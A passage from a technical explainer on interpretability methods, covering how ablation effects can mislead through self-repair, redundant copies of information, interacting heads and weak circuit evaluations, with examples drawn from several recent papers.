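In the smaller model, removing heads that help with the task slightly improved the result. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that these heads do nothing or do harm. The same contribution is easy to see in the larger model, where there is much less existing opposition for the ablation to weaken. The comparison covers one task and an older family of models, but it shows that equal ablation effects in two models need not reflect equal contributions.

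Whether a small effect is misleading depends on how the repair works. Suppose a head adds 0.5 logits to the lead, but ablating it lowers the lead by only 0.2. If a later head always subtracts 60% of what the first head writes, the first head's net contribution to the intact model is 0.2, and the ablation measures it correctly. If instead a backup head adds 0.3 logits only when the first head is ablated, the first head contributes 0.5 to the intact model, and the ablation understates its role.

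Halving the head's output instead of removing it would distinguish the two cases. If the subtraction is proportional to the head's output, the loss should be 0.10 logits. If a backup starts only when the head's output is completely removed, the loss should be 0.25 logits, which is more than the loss from removing the head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a test of this kind on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons had a large effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step they measured how much various later directions in the model contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

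contribution = constant + slope × λ

Here λ is 1 in the intact run, 0 when the neuron's value is halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 when the neuron has its value from the opposite statement. A negative slope marks a counterweight, a direction that opposes the neurons' signal, but less so as the signal weakens. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three steps explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the contributions at two intermediate steps, depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response.

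Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present, and that this single explanation replaces Rushing and Nanda's account of a noisy process that has several causes. The evidence favours proportional responses on this task but does not rule out other mechanisms elsewhere, because they tested one kind of question and chose directions that write words about truth and falsehood. They also acknowledge that another smooth curve could fit the intermediate steps.

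Standing opposition is common in recent models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the output of the one before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exact reversal and 0 means no relation. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. They found no such pattern in GPT-2. GPT-2 models still show self-repair, so correction between neighbouring layers cannot fully explain self-repair.

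An experimenter can measure how much of an ablation's effect self-repair hides by repeating the ablation with later parts of the model held at their values from the intact run. Gupta and colleagues did this for selected backup heads and found that the heads' response to the ablation helped preserve the answer at every model size, even in the larger models where the net repair was small.

### When the information is still there

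Even without self-repair, an ablation can have no effect because it did not remove the information it targeted. In an example from Jiang, a model stores a yes-or-no answer y twice, as (y, y), and a classifier trained to read the answer uses the first copy. Ablating the classifier's direction leaves (0, y). If later layers read the second copy, accuracy does not change, although the model needs the answer. If they read the first copy, accuracy collapses, although the answer is still available in the same layer.

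Neither result shows whether the model needs the information. Jiang's refitted classifiers showed that removing one direction nearly always leaves the information in the activations. Training a new classifier on the ablated activations takes little compute, so it is a good first check on any null result of this kind.

A stronger test removes every copy of the information that a linear classifier can find. The experimenter trains a classifier, removes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats this until no classifier beats chance or the procedure reaches a set limit. Jiang applied this to small models that had to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, or to combine a series of permutations. Removing a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations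 of model and task, while removing random sets with the same number of directions eliminated at most 3.9%. An experimenter who removed only single directions would have wrongly concluded in almost every case that the models did not use the information.

The exception was Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state instead of using attention, on the odd-or-even task. In one of its four training runs, removing 23 directions left a new classifier with 51.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the model still solved the task. This null result is evidence that the information was not necessary at that layer, though a nonlinear copy of it may have survived.

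The method is harder to apply to wider models. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, the procedure usually reached its limit of 256 directions before the classifiers fell to chance. Removing those directions still reduced above-chance accuracy on the odd-or-even task by 89% and 71%, while removing random sets reduced it by less than 3%. Jiang treats the two larger reductions as lower bounds because some of the information remained.

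### When removing a part helps

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, developed a method to find both attention heads whose removal improves the score and heads whose removal lowers it. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, keep the model's weights fixed, and train the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible. A gate may end up near 1 because the head helps, or because closing the gate would make no difference. To distinguish these cases, they train the gates twice, once with slight pressure to open them and once with slight pressure to close them.

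| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close | Predicted effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Score falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Score rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little change |

The irrelevance score is the first gate value multiplied by one minus the second. A head with gate values of 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.90.

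Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions, and trained each set of gates with ten random seeds. When they ablated heads in order of their scores, the probability of the correct text changed as predicted. However, they ran this check in the gated model, where most interfering heads were already nearly off. The check confirms the labels in the gated model that produced them, but an experimenter would still have to ablate the same heads in the intact model to test the labels there.

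The labels also changed between seeds. In the 1-billion-parameter model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one run and 57.2% were interfering in at least one. These figures add up to 129.3%, so at least 29% of heads received both labels. Only 1.2% were facilitating in every run, and 0.2% were interfering in every run. The labels were more consistent for mathematics, where 38.3% of heads were facilitating in every run.

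Nam and colleagues infer that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The two redundant heads from the start of this section would behave this way. If one run closes A's gate, B becomes essential, but another run may close B's gate and make A essential instead. Some of the variation between runs may also be noise from training the gates. Retraining them with the same starting values and different data could help measure that noise.

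A head can therefore have a helpful or a harmful effect depending on the state of the others. When its removal improves the score in an intact model, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The head pushes against the right answer on this task.
- The head pushes towards it, but self-repair more than makes up for the loss, as in Pythia-410M.
- The intact model is overconfident, and almost any damage lowers log-loss by flattening its predictions.

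The head's direct contribution in the intact run distinguishes the first two cases, because it is negative in one and positive in the other. Matched controls test the third. Even a head that pushes against the right answer may be useful elsewhere. The heads that suppress a name the model is about to repeat hurt performance on the John and Mary prompt, where repeating "Mary" is correct, but the same suppression would help wherever repeating a word is a mistake. An experimenter should measure such a head's effect on ordinary text before calling it harmful.

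### What a necessary part contributes

A part with a large effect can be necessary for an answer without producing it. In the name circuit, for example, one group of heads uses the repetition of "John" to send a signal that steers the name movers away from that name. Removing one of these earlier heads could make the model answer "John", even though the head writes neither name. The head is not sufficient for the correct answer either, since its signal has no effect without the name movers.

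The table lists four conclusions that researchers may draw from a large effect, with another explanation for each and an experiment that would test it.

| Conclusion | Other explanation | Further experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The part is enough for the behaviour | Other parts supply the rest | Keep the part and ablate everything else |
| The part computes the answer | It passes on what an earlier part computed | Swap in values from a partner prompt, first in the part and then in its inputs |
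| The part carries information about this prompt | Later layers need its constant output, or fail on an unnatural value | Replace zeros with the mean |
| The model needs the information | Later layers read one copy while others remain | Train a new classifier, then remove every linear copy |

The second experiment has two steps. First, the experimenter replaces the part's value with its value from a partner prompt. If the answer changes to the partner prompt's answer, the part carries information that decides the answer. Then, instead of replacing the part's value directly, the experimenter changes only its input from earlier layers. If the answer changes in the same way, an earlier part may already have computed the information, and the experimenter can trace it back layer by layer.

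Restoring a large piece of the model near the output is weak evidence of where a computation happens. Jiang replaced the residual stream at one position in layer 22 of a 24-layer Mamba model and recovered 97.5% of the lost logit difference on the odd-or-even task. Deleting a single direction there had almost no effect. This late in the model, the stream at that position carries nearly everything the last layers will use, whichever earlier layers produced it.

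### Why single effects are not shares of a behaviour

An effect of 40% means that a part is responsible for 40% of the behaviour only if the parts contribute independently. In the table, a model scores 100 on a task when intact and 0 when parts A and B are both missing.

| How A and B combine | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Sum of single losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half of the score | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
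| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The model needs both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The difference between the last two columns is the interaction:

interaction = loss without both − loss without A − loss without B

It is 0 in the first row, 100 in the second and −100 in the third. Measuring it takes one joint ablation in addition to the two single ones.

A researcher can make the shares add up by averaging each part's loss over the two orders of removal. In the second row, removing A causes a loss of 0 if A is removed first and 100 if it is removed after B, an average of 50. The same calculation gives 50 for each part in all three rows, so the shares add up to 100 but no longer show how the parts combine.

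The interaction also depends on the measure. The two heads that each added 4 logits had no interaction in the logit difference, which fell by 4 when either head was ablated and by 8 when both were. Log-loss rose by 0.018 nats when either head was ablated and by 0.693 when both were, an interaction of about 0.66 nats. A claim that two parts interact should therefore name the measure.

Published percentages need the same caution. Ahmad and colleagues report that a single neuron carries 52.7% of the true-or-false verdict in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because replacing its value with the one from the opposite statement lowered their measure of the verdict from 7.78 to 3.67. Part of that drop comes from adding the opposite statement's signal rather than from removing the original one. The other parts of the model don't necessarily account for the remaining 47.3%, since their separate effects could add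 up to more or less than that. In the models with two such neurons, changing both by a small amount moved the later directions by more than the sum of the shifts from changing each neuron alone.

### Three tests on six published circuits

A circuit is a claim about a whole set of parts, so it calls for tests of the set. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

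- **Preservation.** The circuit alone should perform as well as the full model. On a random prompt, each should have a 40% to 60% chance of beating the other.
- **Localisation.** With the circuit ablated, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the intact model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should change its score more than removing most connections that the experimenters added at random.

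The tests covered two circuits that programmers had compiled into transformers by hand and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Model | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of characters that are x | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier pattern | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
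| Python documentation | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits passed all three tests, as they should. None of the circuits from trained models passed all three, and the two from the largest model failed every one. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit and about 50% of those in the years circuit with little change in how closely either circuit matched the model.

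A circuit can fail the preservation test over a trivial difference, because the test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 logits below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 5 logits too high on half of the prompts and 5 too low on the other half would pass. A pass is also weaker evidence when the sample is small, because in all three tests the circuit passes unless the data show a fault. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the tests for preservation and localisation would miss a real fault.

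They also ran two milder tests against random circuits, which a circuit passes only if the evidence favors it. To test sufficiency, they compared each circuit with random ones of increasing size. The name and years circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. To test partial necessity, they ablated each circuit and compared the damage with that from ablating random connections outside it. All four circuits from trained models passed, but the Python documentation circuit failed when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model.

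In the necessity test with counterfactual ablation, replacing every connection in GPT-2 small did less damage than replacing only the name circuit or the years circuit. This may be because replacing everything gives the model's ordinary output for the altered prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two different prompts. The result did not occur under zero ablation, which fits this explanation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

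### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

A circuit can also pass a test of average performance but fail to explain the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* measured how often circuits agreed with the model, separating prompts the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. On the name task in GPT-2 small, under mean ablation, four circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the correct prompts but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors. The task allows two answers, so random guessing would have reproduced about half of the errors. The circuits did worse because they usually gave the right name when the model gave the wrong one.

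This failure barely affects overall scores, because the errors are rare. The model made 225 mistakes on one test set of 26,000 prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would match the model's answer on 99.1% of those prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

The researchers restored 63 combinations of head and token position that the published name circuit had left out, choosing those that best recovered the model's errors on other prompts. On the 26,000 fresh prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, a larger rise than matched random additions produced. Agreement on the prompts the model answered correctly fell by 0.41 percentage points. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but lost agreement on about 106 other prompts, so the total number of agreements hardly changed. A search that optimised overall agreement could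 therefore easily have left out these heads, although they determine many of the model's errors and can be found by restoring heads on the prompts where the model errs.

Near-ties between answers explain part of the gap between correct and wrong prompts. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers are almost tied, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change which one it chooses. To test this, errors were compared with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. On a set of science questions, one Llama circuit agreed with the model on 80.0% of all correct answers but on only 46.7% of the narrow ones. This is below its 54.9% agreement on errors, so the gap disappeared for that circuit. On the name task, a gap remained for every circuit tested.

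Reproducing an error does not by itself identify its cause. In a related experiment, the researchers tried to reproduce errors by taking the replacement values from prompts that the model had answered incorrectly. This reproduced more errors, but adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name reproduced at least as many. They therefore traced some of the restored signals through the model. In one prompt, a restored head changed the queries of the name-mover heads, and the model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Blocking only that path on new errors of the same kind would test whether the explanation holds beyond the examples it came from.
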